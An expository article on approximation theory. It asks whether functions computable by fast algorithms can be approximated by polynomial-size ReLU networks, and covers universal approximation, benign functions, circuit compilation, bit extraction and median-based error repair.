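# Efficiently computable functions and the size of the neural networks that approximate them

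## The question and the definitions it needs

A feedforward neural network computes a function by taking a list of $d$ numbers, passing them through layers of simple units called neurons, and returning a number. A branch of approximation theory studies which functions such networks can approximate and how many neurons they need. One question connects this field to the theory of computation. If a fast algorithm can evaluate a function of $d$ numbers, is there always a network of moderate size that approximates it, or can even the smallest adequate network be exponentially large? The answer depends on the network's allowed depth, which is its number of layers.

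"Fast" and "moderate" both mean polynomial here, which is at most some fixed power of $d$, such as $d^3$. "Exponential" means growth like $2^d$. For $d = 100$, $d^3$ is a million and $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$, which is too many neurons to build. Because these terms describe growth with $d$, the question concerns a family of functions, one for each $d$, rather than a single function. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) made the question precise in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, and most of the definitions below are theirs.

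### What universal approximation leaves open

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous function on the cube $[0,1]^d$ to within any desired error at every point. The neurons in the proof apply a continuous "sigmoidal" function, which tends to 0 as its input goes to $-\infty$ and to 1 as its input goes to $+\infty$. Cybenko put no limit on the number of neurons or the size of their weights, so the theorem does not answer the question of network size.

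The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one-hidden-layer networks could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily closely. Standard theorems of functional analysis then imply that the points of the cube can be given positive and negative weights, not zero everywhere, such that every possible neuron's weighted total output is exactly zero. Cybenko showed that no such weighting exists for sigmoidal neurons. The proof therefore establishes that an approximating network exists without constructing it or giving the number of neurons it needs.

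Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved a similar theorem by another route in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. It holds "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available". They wrote that they had not addressed how many units a given accuracy requires, and they left the "scaling up" problem, how that number grows with the input dimension, to later work. Cybenko guessed that "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms", where each term is one neuron.

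Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, under mild regularity assumptions, universal approximation holds if and only if the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted input, is not a polynomial. If the activation is a polynomial of degree $k$, then any sum of neurons is also a polynomial of degree at most $k$, however many neurons there are. Nearly all the activation functions people use are nonpolynomial, so universal approximation holds for them.

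A count of neurons means little until one fixes the activation function. In the same paper, Leshno and colleagues observed that one can design a single continuous activation such that one neuron, with suitable weights, approximates any continuous function of one variable on any interval. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents a result of this kind, in which the network size does not depend on the accuracy, as a reason to interpret universal approximation with caution.

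For ordinary activations, explicit neuron counts do exist. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a construction for functions with bounded derivatives up to some order, and the network's size grows exponentially with $d$. But such a construction has to work for every function of the given smoothness, including functions that no algorithm could evaluate in a reasonable time. Functions that are easy to compute may need far fewer neurons. We cannot tell whether they do from smoothness alone, so the definitions also have to cover algorithms.

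### Networks, depth and size

In a ReLU network (short for "rectified linear unit") each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs

$$[z]_+ = \max\{0, z\}.$$

The output neuron returns its weighted sum unchanged. With one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, the network computes

$$N(\mathbf{x}) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,[\langle \mathbf{w}_j, \mathbf{x}\rangle + b_j]_+ ,$$

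where $\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x}\rangle$ stands for $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. The depth of a network is the number of hidden layers plus one, so this network has depth 2. Its width is the number of neurons in its largest layer, and its size is the total number of neurons.

The larger of two numbers makes a small example:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = [x_1 - x_2]_+ + [x_2]_+ - [-x_2]_+ .$$

That is three hidden neurons and an output neuron: depth 2, width 3, size 4.

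No depth-2 ReLU network of any finite size computes the maximum of three numbers exactly. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) uses this fact to contrast exact computation with approximation. Depth-2 networks can still get as close to that maximum as we like on the cube, by the universal approximation theorem. We therefore need to define "close" before we can ask how large a network must be.

### Two ways to be close

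The strict way looks at the worst input. The $L_\infty$ error of a network $N$ against a target $f$ is the largest gap anywhere on the cube,

$$\|f - N\|_\infty = \sup_{\mathbf{x} \in [0,1]^d} |f(\mathbf{x}) - N(\mathbf{x})| .$$

The lenient way averages. Fix a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the inputs come; the $L_2$ error is the root mean squared gap,

$$\|f - N\|_{L_2(\mathcal{D})} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(\mathbf{x}) - N(\mathbf{x}))^2} .$$

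The two can disagree badly, even for one variable. Let $f(x)$ be 0 for $x < \tfrac12$ and 1 from $\tfrac12$ on. For a small $\Delta$, take the network with two hidden neurons

$$N(x) = \left[\tfrac{1}{\Delta}\left(x - \tfrac12 + \Delta\right)\right]_+ - \left[\tfrac{1}{\Delta}\left(x - \tfrac12\right)\right]_+ .$$

$N$ stays at 0 until $\tfrac12 - \Delta$, rises linearly to 1 at $\tfrac12$, and stays there, so it differs from $f$ only on an interval of width $\Delta$. If $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the mean squared gap is $\Delta/3$, and $\Delta = 0.0003$ gives an $L_2$ error of 0.01. The $L_\infty$ error is 1 for every $\Delta$, because just to the left of $\tfrac12$ the network is already near 1 while $f$ is still 0. No ReLU network of any size can have an $L_\infty$ error below $\tfrac12$, because ReLU networks are continuous and $f$ jumps by 1.

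Vardi and colleagues use the same ramp to extract the binary digits of an input, which are also step functions. Their networks fail on the slivers, so inputs must rarely land there. To ensure this, they assume a polynomially bounded marginal density, which means that each coordinate's probability density is at most some $M$ that is polynomial in $d$. A sliver of width $\Delta$ then has probability at most $M\Delta$, and a small enough $\Delta$ makes this as small as needed.

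A small $L_\infty$ error implies a small $L_2$ error under every distribution on the cube, but the step function shows that the converse is false. Impossibility results are stronger in $L_2$, because a proof that no small network is close in $L_2$ also rules out closeness in $L_\infty$.

Vardi and colleagues say that polynomial-size networks of depth $k$ can approximate $f$ if, for every accuracy of the form $1/\text{poly}(d)$, some depth-$k$ network of size $\text{poly}(d)$ comes that close to $f$ in $L_2$ distance. Here $\text{poly}(d)$ means some polynomial in $d$. A depth separation is a function that polynomial-size networks of one depth can approximate and polynomial-size networks of some smaller depth cannot. Many published depth separations are stronger than this definition requires, because the shallower networks fail even at an accuracy that stays fixed as $d$ grows. A size separation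 compares total size, regardless of depth. For example, networks with on the order of $d$ neurons might reach some accuracy $1/\text{poly}(d)$ that networks of a smaller order of size cannot reach at any depth.

### How fast a function may vary

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{y})| \le L\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs, where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary Euclidean distance. It caps the steepness of the function. The step function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the ramp that approximates it has constant $1/\Delta$.

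A function with a polynomial Lipschitz constant can still oscillate rapidly. For example, $\sin(\tfrac12\pi d^3\|\mathbf{x}\|)$, which appears in work on two-layer networks, has slopes up to $\tfrac12\pi d^3$. This bound is polynomial in $d$, but it is already about 1,571 when $d = 10$. The function $\sin(2^d x_1)$ has slopes up to $2^d$, which is not polynomial, even though an algorithm that receives enough digits of $x_1$ can evaluate it quickly.

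A Lipschitz constant is meaningful only relative to the size of the domain. If a function has constant 1 on a ball of radius $R$, shrinking the ball to radius 1 gives a function with constant $R$. Multiplying the first-layer weights by $R$ turns any network that approximates the original function into one that approximates the new function, with the same number of neurons. Safran points out that this kind of rescaling can trade the radius of the inputs, the Lipschitz constant and the required accuracy against one another. The definitions that follow therefore require inputs in $[0,1]^d$ and outputs in $[0,1]$.

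### What it means for an algorithm to compute a real function

An algorithm can read only finitely many digits, so it receives each coordinate as a string of $c$ binary digits and returns the value of the function to $c$ binary digits, with an error of at most $2^{-c}$. We still need to determine how large $c$ must be.

The number of binary digits needed per coordinate depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $f$. Cutting every coordinate off after $c$ digits moves the input by at most $\sqrt{d}/2^c$, so it changes the value of $f$ by at most $L\sqrt{d}/2^c$. This bound is at most $\epsilon$ when $2^c \ge L\sqrt{d}/\epsilon$. If $L$ and $1/\epsilon$ are polynomial in $d$, the right-hand side is too, so $c$ only has to be of order $\log d$, written $\mathcal{O}(\log d)$. With $d = 100$, $L = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, 14 digits per coordinate are enough, or 1,400 for the whole input. With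 $L = 2^{100}$ instead, each coordinate takes about 110 digits.

Vardi and colleagues call a function $f:[0,1]^d \to [0,1]$ *benign* if its Lipschitz constant is polynomial in $d$ and, for every $c = \mathcal{O}(\log d)$, there is an algorithm that takes the coordinates to $c$ bits and returns $f(\mathbf{x})$ to $c$ bits in time at most exponential in $d$. If polynomial time is enough, the function is *polynomial-time benign*. This narrower class matches the opening question, about functions that a fast algorithm can evaluate. They also define a looser class, *semi-benign* functions, whose Lipschitz constant may be exponential. The algorithm for a semi-benign function must handle inputs with polynomially many bits per coordinate, for the reason the 110 digits illustrate.

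| Class | Lipschitz constant | Bits per input coordinate | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time benign | $\text{poly}(d)$ | $\mathcal{O}(\log d)$ | polynomial in $d$ |
| Benign | $\text{poly}(d)$ | $\mathcal{O}(\log d)$ | exponential in $d$ |
| Semi-benign | $2^{\text{poly}(d)}$ | $\text{poly}(d)$ | exponential in $d$ |

In all three classes the answer needs only $\mathcal{O}(\log d)$ correct bits.

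The time condition is reasonable because people use functions they can evaluate. Computability in exponential time is a very weak requirement. Even polynomial time is a fairly weak one at this precision, because algorithms can compute sums, products, quotients, roots, exponentials, logarithms, sines, cosines and combinations of these to $m$ bits in time polynomial in $m$.

Vardi and colleagues justify the Lipschitz condition by appealing to learning. Slightly changing the pixel values of a photograph should not greatly change the probabilities of its possible labels, and gradient-based training, the usual way of fitting a network, tends to struggle with targets that vary very fast. The argument fits probabilities better than yes-or-no labels, which have to jump somewhere, as the step function does. The condition also applies only to the target, so the approximating network can be arbitrarily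 steep, and the ramp above is an example of a very steep one.

### Circuits, and one program for all lengths

Much of what researchers know about the size of networks comes from the older field of circuit complexity, where inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s. The circuit most similar to a ReLU network is the threshold circuit. Each of its units, including the output unit, is a gate that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. The weights can be exponentially large, but one can always assume that they are whole numbers with polynomially many digits.

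A single gate with weights $w_1, w_2$ and constant $b$ cannot compute the function that is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The gate would have to output 1 on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, hence $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. It would also have to output 0 on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, hence $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, which is a contradiction. Three gates in two layers can compute the function: one outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, another outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2 - 1 > 0$, and the output gate outputs 1 when the first minus the second is positive.

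$\mathsf{TC}^0_k$ is the class of functions that threshold circuits of depth $k$ and polynomial size can compute. A function is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if it is in $\mathsf{TC}^0_k$ for some $k$ that does not depend on the input length.

Three more classes group problems by difficulty without reference to layers. $\mathsf{P}$ contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, and $\mathsf{EXP}$ contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. $\mathsf{P/poly}$ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with no limit on depth.

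The difference between $\mathsf{P}$ and $\mathsf{P/poly}$ matters for networks. An algorithm is one finite text that has to handle inputs of every length. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem takes a separate circuit for each length. The definition of $\mathsf{P/poly}$ doesn't require these circuits to resemble one another, or require that anyone be able to find them. As a result, $\mathsf{P/poly}$ contains problems that no algorithm can solve. One such problem is to decide, given an input of length $n$, whether program number $n$ in a fixed numbering of all computer programs eventually halts. An algorithm for this problem would solve the halting problem, so none exists. Yet for each $n$ the answer is the same for every input, so a tiny circuit can ignore its input and output that answer.

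As with circuits, a neural network for $d = 100$ and one for $d = 101$ may have nothing in common. Vardi and colleagues note that a function may therefore have a polynomial-size network for every $d$ and still not be computable in exponential time, because finding the networks may take longer than that. This also makes lower bounds harder to prove. To show that a function needs large networks, one has to rule out every small network for infinitely many values of $d$, including networks that nobody could ever discover.

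### Two test functions

Two functions of 0/1 vectors serve as standard examples. Both take a pair $\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}$ of vectors of length $d$, so $2d$ bits in all, and both depend only on the number of positions where the two vectors are 1 together. Inner product mod 2 is the parity of that number,

$$\mathrm{IP}_d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = x_1y_1 + \dots + x_dy_d \bmod 2 .$$

Disjointness, $\mathrm{DISJ}_d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})$, is 1 if there is no such position and 0 otherwise. The name comes from reading each vector as a list of a set's members.

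If $\mathbf{x} = (1,0,1,1)$ and $\mathbf{y} = (1,1,1,0)$, both vectors are 1 in the first and third positions, so the count is 2. Since the count is even, $\mathrm{IP}_4 = 0$, and since it is not zero, $\mathrm{DISJ}_4 = 0$. Changing the last bit of $\mathbf{y}$ to 1 raises the count to 3, which changes $\mathrm{IP}_4$ to 1 and leaves $\mathrm{DISJ}_4$ at 0.

An algorithm can evaluate either function in one pass over the positions, so both are in $\mathsf{P}$. They are defined only on bits, but they can be extended to a cube of real numbers. Different corners of the cube are at least distance 1 apart, so a function can change from 0 to 1 between them without a steep slope. Vardi and colleagues prove that for every function $g$ from $\{0,1\}^d$ to $\{0,1\}$, there is a function on all of $[0,1]^d$ that agrees with $g$ at the corners and has Lipschitz constant at most 4, whatever $d$ is. If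 $g$ is in $\mathsf{P}$, the extension is computable in polynomial time. Inner product and disjointness therefore both extend to polynomial-time benign functions. The same proof gives a distribution on the cube, with polynomially bounded marginal density, under which the extension is at least as hard for networks to approximate in $L_2$ as $g$ is on uniformly random corners.

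## Turning an algorithm into a network when depth is unrestricted

If a network may have as many layers as it needs, every polynomial-time benign function has a polynomial-size network that approximates it. The proof converts the algorithm into a Boolean circuit and replaces the circuit's gates with neurons. An initial block of the network converts the real inputs into binary digits, and the output neuron converts digits back into a number. Most of the details come from proofs by Vardi and colleagues that use this construction. The running example is a function of 16 variables with Lipschitz constant 1, approximated with an error of at most 0.01.

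### From running time to gates

An algorithm may loop, but a network is a fixed arrangement of units that each act once. We can conveniently convert the algorithm first into a Boolean circuit, which is also fixed and has no loops, and then into a network. The circuit is made of AND, OR and NOT gates that each act on one or two bits.

The standard model of an algorithm is the Turing machine. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is over one cell and in one of finitely many states. In each step the head rewrites the symbol under it, changes state and moves one cell left or right. If the machine stops within $T$ steps, its run can be recorded in a table with a row for each step and a column for each cell the head could reach. Each entry gives the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the head's state. The table has about $T$ rows and at most about $2T$ columns,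 because the head can move at most $T$ cells in either direction. Each entry depends only on the entries for the same cell and its two neighbours in the row above, so the same small group of gates can compute every entry from those three. The whole table therefore takes on the order of $T^2$ gates.

A more careful construction needs only about $T \log T$ gates. It first modifies the machine so that the head's movements don't depend on the data, which lengthens the run by a factor of order $\log T$. The head's position at each step is then known in advance, so only the cell under the head needs new gates. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) quotes this bound from textbooks.

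For a polynomial-time benign function, $T$ is polynomial in $d$, so the circuit has polynomially many gates. This is the only step that uses the running time. An algorithm that took $2^d$ steps would give a circuit with more than $2^d$ gates, although a smaller circuit for the same function might exist.

### From gates to neurons

On bits $a$ and $b$, the gates become

$$\mathrm{AND}(a,b) = [a+b-1]_+, \qquad \mathrm{NOT}(a) = 1-a, \qquad \mathrm{OR}(a,b) = 1-[1-a-b]_+ .$$

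NOT doesn't need a neuron of its own, because the next neuron can absorb $1-a$ into its weights and constant. A threshold gate takes two neurons. If its weights are whole numbers, the sum $z$ that it compares with 0 is a whole number too, and

$$[z]_+ - [z-1]_+$$

is 0 for $z \le 0$ and 1 for $z \ge 1$. (For a gate that should output 1 already at $z = 0$, use $[z+1]_+ - [z]_+$.) Vardi and colleagues count $2s + q$ neurons for a threshold circuit with $s$ gates and $q$ outputs, and their whole construction adds only two layers to the circuit's own, which matters once the depth is fixed.

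In a layered network, a value used in a later layer has to pass through every layer in between. A neuron that outputs $[a]_+$ can copy a value $a$ to the next layer, since $[a]_+ = a$ when $a$ is not negative. These copies multiply the size by at most the depth, so the size stays polynomial.

The formulas also give outputs between 0 and 1 when $a$ and $b$ are fractions between 0 and 1 instead of bits, and $[z]_+ - [z-1]_+$ lies in that range for every real $z$. So an error early in the network can make the answer wrong but not huge.

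### Extracting the binary digits of a real input

The inputs are real numbers, and the gates need bits. Let $r_g(x)$ be the two-neuron ramp from the step-function example, which now reaches 1 at the point $g$ instead of at $\tfrac12$. Two digits of $x$ take three ramps:

$$b_1 = r_{1/2}(x), \qquad b_2 = r_{1/4}(x) - r_{1/2}(x) + r_{3/4}(x).$$

For $x = 0.6$, the ramps at $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$ equal 1 and the ramp at $\tfrac34$ equals 0. The digits are therefore $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, which represent $\tfrac12$, the largest multiple of $\tfrac14$ that is at most 0.6.

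For $c$ digits, this method needs a ramp at each of the $2^c - 1$ grid points inside the interval. When $c$ is logarithmic in $d$, the number of ramps is polynomial in $d$, which is acceptable. Eleven digits take 2,047 ramps, or 4,094 neurons, per coordinate, all in one hidden layer. A semi-benign function that needs 110 digits per coordinate would take about $2^{110}$ ramps for each coordinate.

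Extra depth makes the digits much cheaper. Vardi and colleagues use a construction by the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky, which starts from the tent-shaped function

$$\varphi(z) = [2z]_+ - [4z-2]_+ .$$

On $[0,1]$ it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it $j$ times in a row gives a wave $\varphi^j$ with $2^{j-1}$ identical triangles, at a cost of only $2j$ neurons. Apart from the grid points themselves, the $j$-th digit of $x$ is 1 exactly when

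$$\varphi^j\!\left(x - 2^{-j-1}\right) \ge \tfrac12,$$

and one more ramp makes this comparison. Each digit takes $\mathcal{O}(c)$ neurons, so all the digits of all the coordinates together take $\mathcal{O}(d\,c^2)$, which is $\mathcal{O}(d \log^2 d)$ for benign functions. Eleven digits now take 154 neurons per coordinate instead of 4,094, before counting copies.

Both methods fail on thin slivers next to the grid points. With eleven digits, the first method changes its output from 01111111111 to 10000000000 as $x$ crosses $\tfrac12$. In the sliver just below $\tfrac12$, all eleven outputs are fractions. The gates then compute with numbers that are not bits, and the result can be wrong. For example, the exclusive or of two bits can be computed as $a + b - 2[a+b-1]_+$. If both inputs are the same digit, the result is 0 when the digit is 0 or 1, but 1 when the digit is $\tfrac12$. A circuit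 that computes the constant 0 this way becomes a network whose output rises to 1 in the middle of a sliver.

In approximation theory, "bit extraction" often means reading digits from a weight rather than from the input. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) describes networks that pack many digits into a single weight $\theta$ and unpack them one at a time. In base 2, each step outputs the leading digit $b_1$ and keeps $2\theta - b_1$ for the next step. The designer chooses $\theta$ and can keep it away from the ramps, for example by writing the digits in base 3 and never using the digit 2. Every $\theta$ with leading digit 0 then lies in $[0, \tfrac16]$ and every $\theta$ with leading digit 1 lies in $[\tfrac13, \tfrac12]$, so the ramp $[6\theta - 1]_+ - [6\theta - 2]_+$ rises entirely inside the gap. But the designer can't choose the input $x$,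 so some inputs land on the slope of each ramp.

### The error budget

The circuit ends with $c$ output bits $b_1, \dots, b_c$, and the output neuron adds them up as

$$b_1 2^{-1} + b_2 2^{-2} + \dots + b_c 2^{-c}.$$

This is a plain weighted sum, so it needs no further layer. It remains to choose $c$. Vardi and colleagues take

$$c = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{4L\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon} \right\rceil,$$

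where $L \ge 1$ bounds the Lipschitz constant and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. The factor 4 leaves room for the other errors besides cutting off the input. In the example, $4 \cdot 1 \cdot 4 / 0.01 = 1600$, and $\log_2 1600$ is about 10.6. That makes 11 bits per coordinate and 176 for the whole input.

| Source of error | Bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting each coordinate off after $c$ digits | $L\sqrt{d}/2^c \le \epsilon/4$ | 0.0020 |
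| The algorithm's own rounding | $2^{-c} \le \epsilon/4$ | 0.0005 |
| Slivers, in $L_2$ | $\epsilon/2$ | 0.0050 |

The last row uses the fact that the outputs stay between 0 and 1, so the network's error is at most 1 even on a sliver, where it may be completely wrong. Vardi and colleagues make the ramps so steep that a random input has a coordinate in a sliver with probability at most $\epsilon^2/4$. The slivers then contribute at most $\epsilon^2/4$ to the mean squared error, or $\epsilon/2$ after taking the square root.

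The ramps have to be very steep. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the cube and each sliver takes up a fraction $\Delta$ of the distance between grid points. The probability that one of the 16 coordinates lies in a sliver is at most $16\Delta$. This probability must not exceed 0.000025, so $\Delta$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and the ramps have slope $2^{11}/\Delta$, or about 1.3 billion. A weight this large takes only about 31 binary digits to write down, and in general the slopes are polynomial in $d$.

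Suppose the algorithm's running time on a 176-bit input is the square of the input length, so $T = 176^2 = 30{,}976$. Ignoring constant factors, $T \log_2 T$ is then about 460,000 gates. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, show that a network can be built for any function of $B$ bits, even without a fast algorithm, and that order $2^B$ nonzero weights are enough. For $B = 176$, $2^B$ is about $10^{53}$.

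### Making the error small at every input

The error budget fails in $L_\infty$, because errors on the slivers count in full however thin the slivers are. To fix this, we can run several copies of the network on slightly shifted inputs and take the median of their outputs.

Let $h = 2^{-c}$ be the distance between grid points and $\delta$ the width of a sliver, and make the ramps steep enough that $(2d+1)\delta \le h$. Use $2d+1$ copies of the network, with the one-layer digit extractor. Copy number $k$, for $k = 0, 1, \dots, 2d$, receives the input with $k\delta$ added to every coordinate, which has the same effect as shifting the grid the other way. (The extractor has no ramp at 1, so it treats a shifted coordinate slightly above 1 as part of the last cell.)

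Across the copies, the coordinate $x_i$ takes the values $x_i, x_i + \delta, \dots, x_i + 2d\delta$. Any two of these are at least $\delta$ apart, so they cannot both lie in the same sliver. They also cannot lie in two different slivers, because points in different slivers are more than $h - \delta$ apart and the values span only $2d\delta \le h - \delta$. So each coordinate lies in a sliver in at most one copy, and the $d$ coordinates together affect at most $d$ copies. The other copies, at least $d+1$ of the $2d+1$, have all their digits correct.

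A good copy rounds its shifted input down to a grid point. The shift and the rounding go in opposite directions and each is at most $h$, so the grid point differs from $x$ by at most $h$ in every coordinate. By the first two rows of the table, that copy's output is within $\epsilon/2$ of $f(x)$. The median is also within this range, because it could fall below the range only if $d+1$ outputs did, and at most $d$ copies are bad. The same argument applies above the range.

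The example needs 33 copies, and the error is below 0.0025 at every point of the cube. The slivers only have to be narrow enough for the copies to miss them, so the slope of the ramps can be $33 \cdot 2^{11} = 67{,}584$ instead of the 1.3 billion in the $L_2$ version. Since a small $L_\infty$ error implies a small $L_2$ error under every distribution, the marginal density no longer has to be polynomially bounded.

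Published work on smooth functions has used this argument. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, called the union of the slivers the "trifling region" and corrected the approximation there with a network about $3^d$ times as wide and $2d$ layers deeper. The factor $3^d$ is constant for a fixed dimension, but it breaks a polynomial bound when $d$ grows, and at $d=16$ it is already about 43 million. Siegel (2022), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, built ReLU networks that sort a list and output the entry of any chosen rank. Nagler gives a smaller construction, which takes the median over $2d+1$ points shifted along the diagonal of the cube.

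The median itself is cheap enough. One ReLU neuron is enough to put two numbers in order:

$$\max(a,b) = a + [b-a]_+, \qquad \min(a,b) = b - [b-a]_+ .$$

Repeated comparisons of this kind sort the whole list, and the middle entry is the median. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart list a ReLU median of $2n+1$ numbers with depth $11n+3$ and width $6n+3$, so 33 numbers take depth 179 and width 99. Approximate medians can be much shallower. In *The Median is Easier than it Looks*, Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026) constructed one whose depth is 46 for any number of inputs and whose width is proportional to that number. But its error is small only on average over uniformly random lists, and the repair needs a median that is accurate for every list, including those in which the bad copies agree.

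### General theorems on compiling algorithms

Several authors have turned this kind of construction into a general theorem, with different assumptions about the input. Poggio proves that if a function is efficiently computable, then for every input precision $n$ and output precision $m$ there is a network of size and depth polynomial in $n + m$ that achieves an error of at most $2^{-m}$. This network receives the digits of $x$, not $x$ itself. Poggio then adds the rounding error for a Lipschitz function and concludes that the approximation is uniform on the cube. This holds for a digit extractor followed by the network. But an exact digit extractor is discontinuous, so the combination is not a ReLU network acting on $x$. Constructing one also requires the ramps and the median.

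Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart avoid the slivers by working with the numbers that a digital computer can store. These lie on a grid, and the construction only has to be exact there. The paper gives a ReLU replacement for each gate on a long list, including logical operations, modular arithmetic, maxima and medians, and then swaps the gates one by one, so the network is wired the same way as the circuit. For a Turing machine that runs for $T$ steps, the network has depth $\mathcal{O}(T)$. The paper gives its size both as order $T \log T$ and as order $T^2 \log T$, which are both polynomial in $T$.

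Some algorithms need no digits at all. Take a graph with $k$ vertices and a length for every edge, and ask for the shortest distance between every pair of vertices. The classical Floyd–Warshall method goes through the vertices $l$ one at a time and replaces each current distance $D_{ij}$ by

$$\min(D_{ij},\; D_{il} + D_{lj}).$$

ReLU neurons compute sums and minima exactly on real numbers, so the compiled network has no slivers and no rounding error. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart give its size as $\mathcal{O}(k^3)$ nonzero weights. This exact compilation works because the method never branches on a comparison. An algorithm that does one thing if $x_1 > x_2$ and something unrelated otherwise has a discontinuous intermediate step, even if its final output is continuous.

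*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) develops this real-valued approach further, using circuits with gates such as addition, multiplication, maxima, roots and division. If a circuit computes $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere on a cube, the paper's theorem gives a network with error at most $2\varepsilon$ and explicit bounds on its depth, width and number of weights. One motivating example compares $\sqrt{x}$ with a typical path of Brownian motion, a random curve that is jagged at every scale. The two are about equally smooth by the classical measure, which gives an estimate of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ neurons for both. Counting the operations in an algorithm for $\sqrt{x}$ reduces the estimate for that function to order $\varepsilon^{-1}$.

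The theorem assumes that at least one activation function is not piecewise linear, so it does not cover pure ReLU networks, which the paper treats as the well-understood case. The bound on the number of weights is modest for circuits that only add and multiply. If the circuits also contain maxima, the bound includes a term $k^{\Delta}$, where $k \ge 2$ is the largest number of inputs to a gate and $\Delta$ is the depth of the circuit. This term is exponential in the depth, and a polynomial-time algorithm can have a circuit of polynomial depth, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a polynomial-size network. Simulating the algorithm on binary digits does, because each gate needs only a few neurons however deep the circuit is.

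### Compositional sparsity and the curse of dimensionality

The "curse of dimensionality" is the exponential growth in cost that comes with more input variables. For smooth functions it is a theorem. Nagler shows that ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $H$ can approximate all functions on $[0,1]^d$ with smoothness $s$ to within an error of order

$$(W^2 H^2 \log W)^{-s/d},$$

and that no networks of this width and depth do better if their weights are at most polynomial in $W$. With $s = 1$, which roughly means Lipschitz functions, $d = 16$ and an error of 0.01, the expression in brackets has to be about $10^{32}$. Constants aside, that takes on the order of $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ neurons. A function with a fast algorithm can do far better, as the estimate of 460,000 gates illustrates.

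Poggio explains the difference by compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be computed by a network of polynomially many steps that each take only a few inputs. For example, the product of eight numbers can be computed by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one number remains. Earlier work showed that if each step takes at most $k$ inputs and has smoothness $r$, then deep networks need on the order of $\epsilon^{-k/r}$ neurons per step, so the exponent contains $k$ instead of $d$. Poggio's theorem is that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse at every finite precision, because the circuit of a fast algorithm has gates with at most three inputs. Poggio thinks this explains the good approximation rates of deep networks, their generalization, and a supposed advantage in optimization.

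The explanation is right about size, except for one gap in the definition. Poggio fixes $d$ and requires only that the running time be polynomial in the number of digits. A function that interpolates between arbitrary values at the $2^d$ corners of the cube meets this definition, because for fixed $d$ a machine with all $2^d$ values built into its program evaluates it in time polynomial in the number of digits. Yet the program and the circuit may both be exponentially large in $d$. The definition of a polynomial-time benign function closes this gap by requiring the running time to be polynomial in $d$ as well.

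The compilation theorem is less convincing as an account of why depth helps. Poggio calls depth a "mathematical necessity" for representing compositionally sparse functions efficiently, but a single output neuron can compute the sum of $d$ numbers, which has the same tree structure as their product. To show that a particular function needs depth, one must prove that every shallow network for it is large, and the theorem cannot do that because it only constructs networks.

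The constructed network is also very deep. Its depth grows with the depth of the circuit, which is about the algorithm's running time if the circuit simulates the algorithm step by step. An algorithm that takes a million steps becomes a network with roughly a million layers. Some algorithms have much shallower circuits because many of their steps can run in parallel, but nobody knows how to build such circuits for every fast algorithm. The networks people train have far fewer layers, and the theorem does not establish that a polynomial-size network with ten layers, for example, can approximate every efficiently computable function.

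Poggio's claim about optimization has the least support. Anyone who has the program can write down the circuit and the network's weights in polynomial time, whereas training starts from examples. Poggio does state a learning result for simple models that predict a sequence one element at a time, but their training data encode the function's computation graph gate by gate, so anyone who can produce the data already has the circuit. Bounds on network size cannot settle whether training can find the weights from inputs and outputs alone.

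## Functions that do need huge networks, and which condition each one breaks

A function needs a huge network at every depth only if it varies too fast to be benign or has no polynomial-time algorithm. Some functions with Lipschitz constant 1 need exponentially large networks, but nobody knows an algorithm that evaluates them. Other functions are trivial to evaluate under the definition of computability, but no polynomial-size network can approximate them because they are too steep.

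### Smooth functions outnumber small networks

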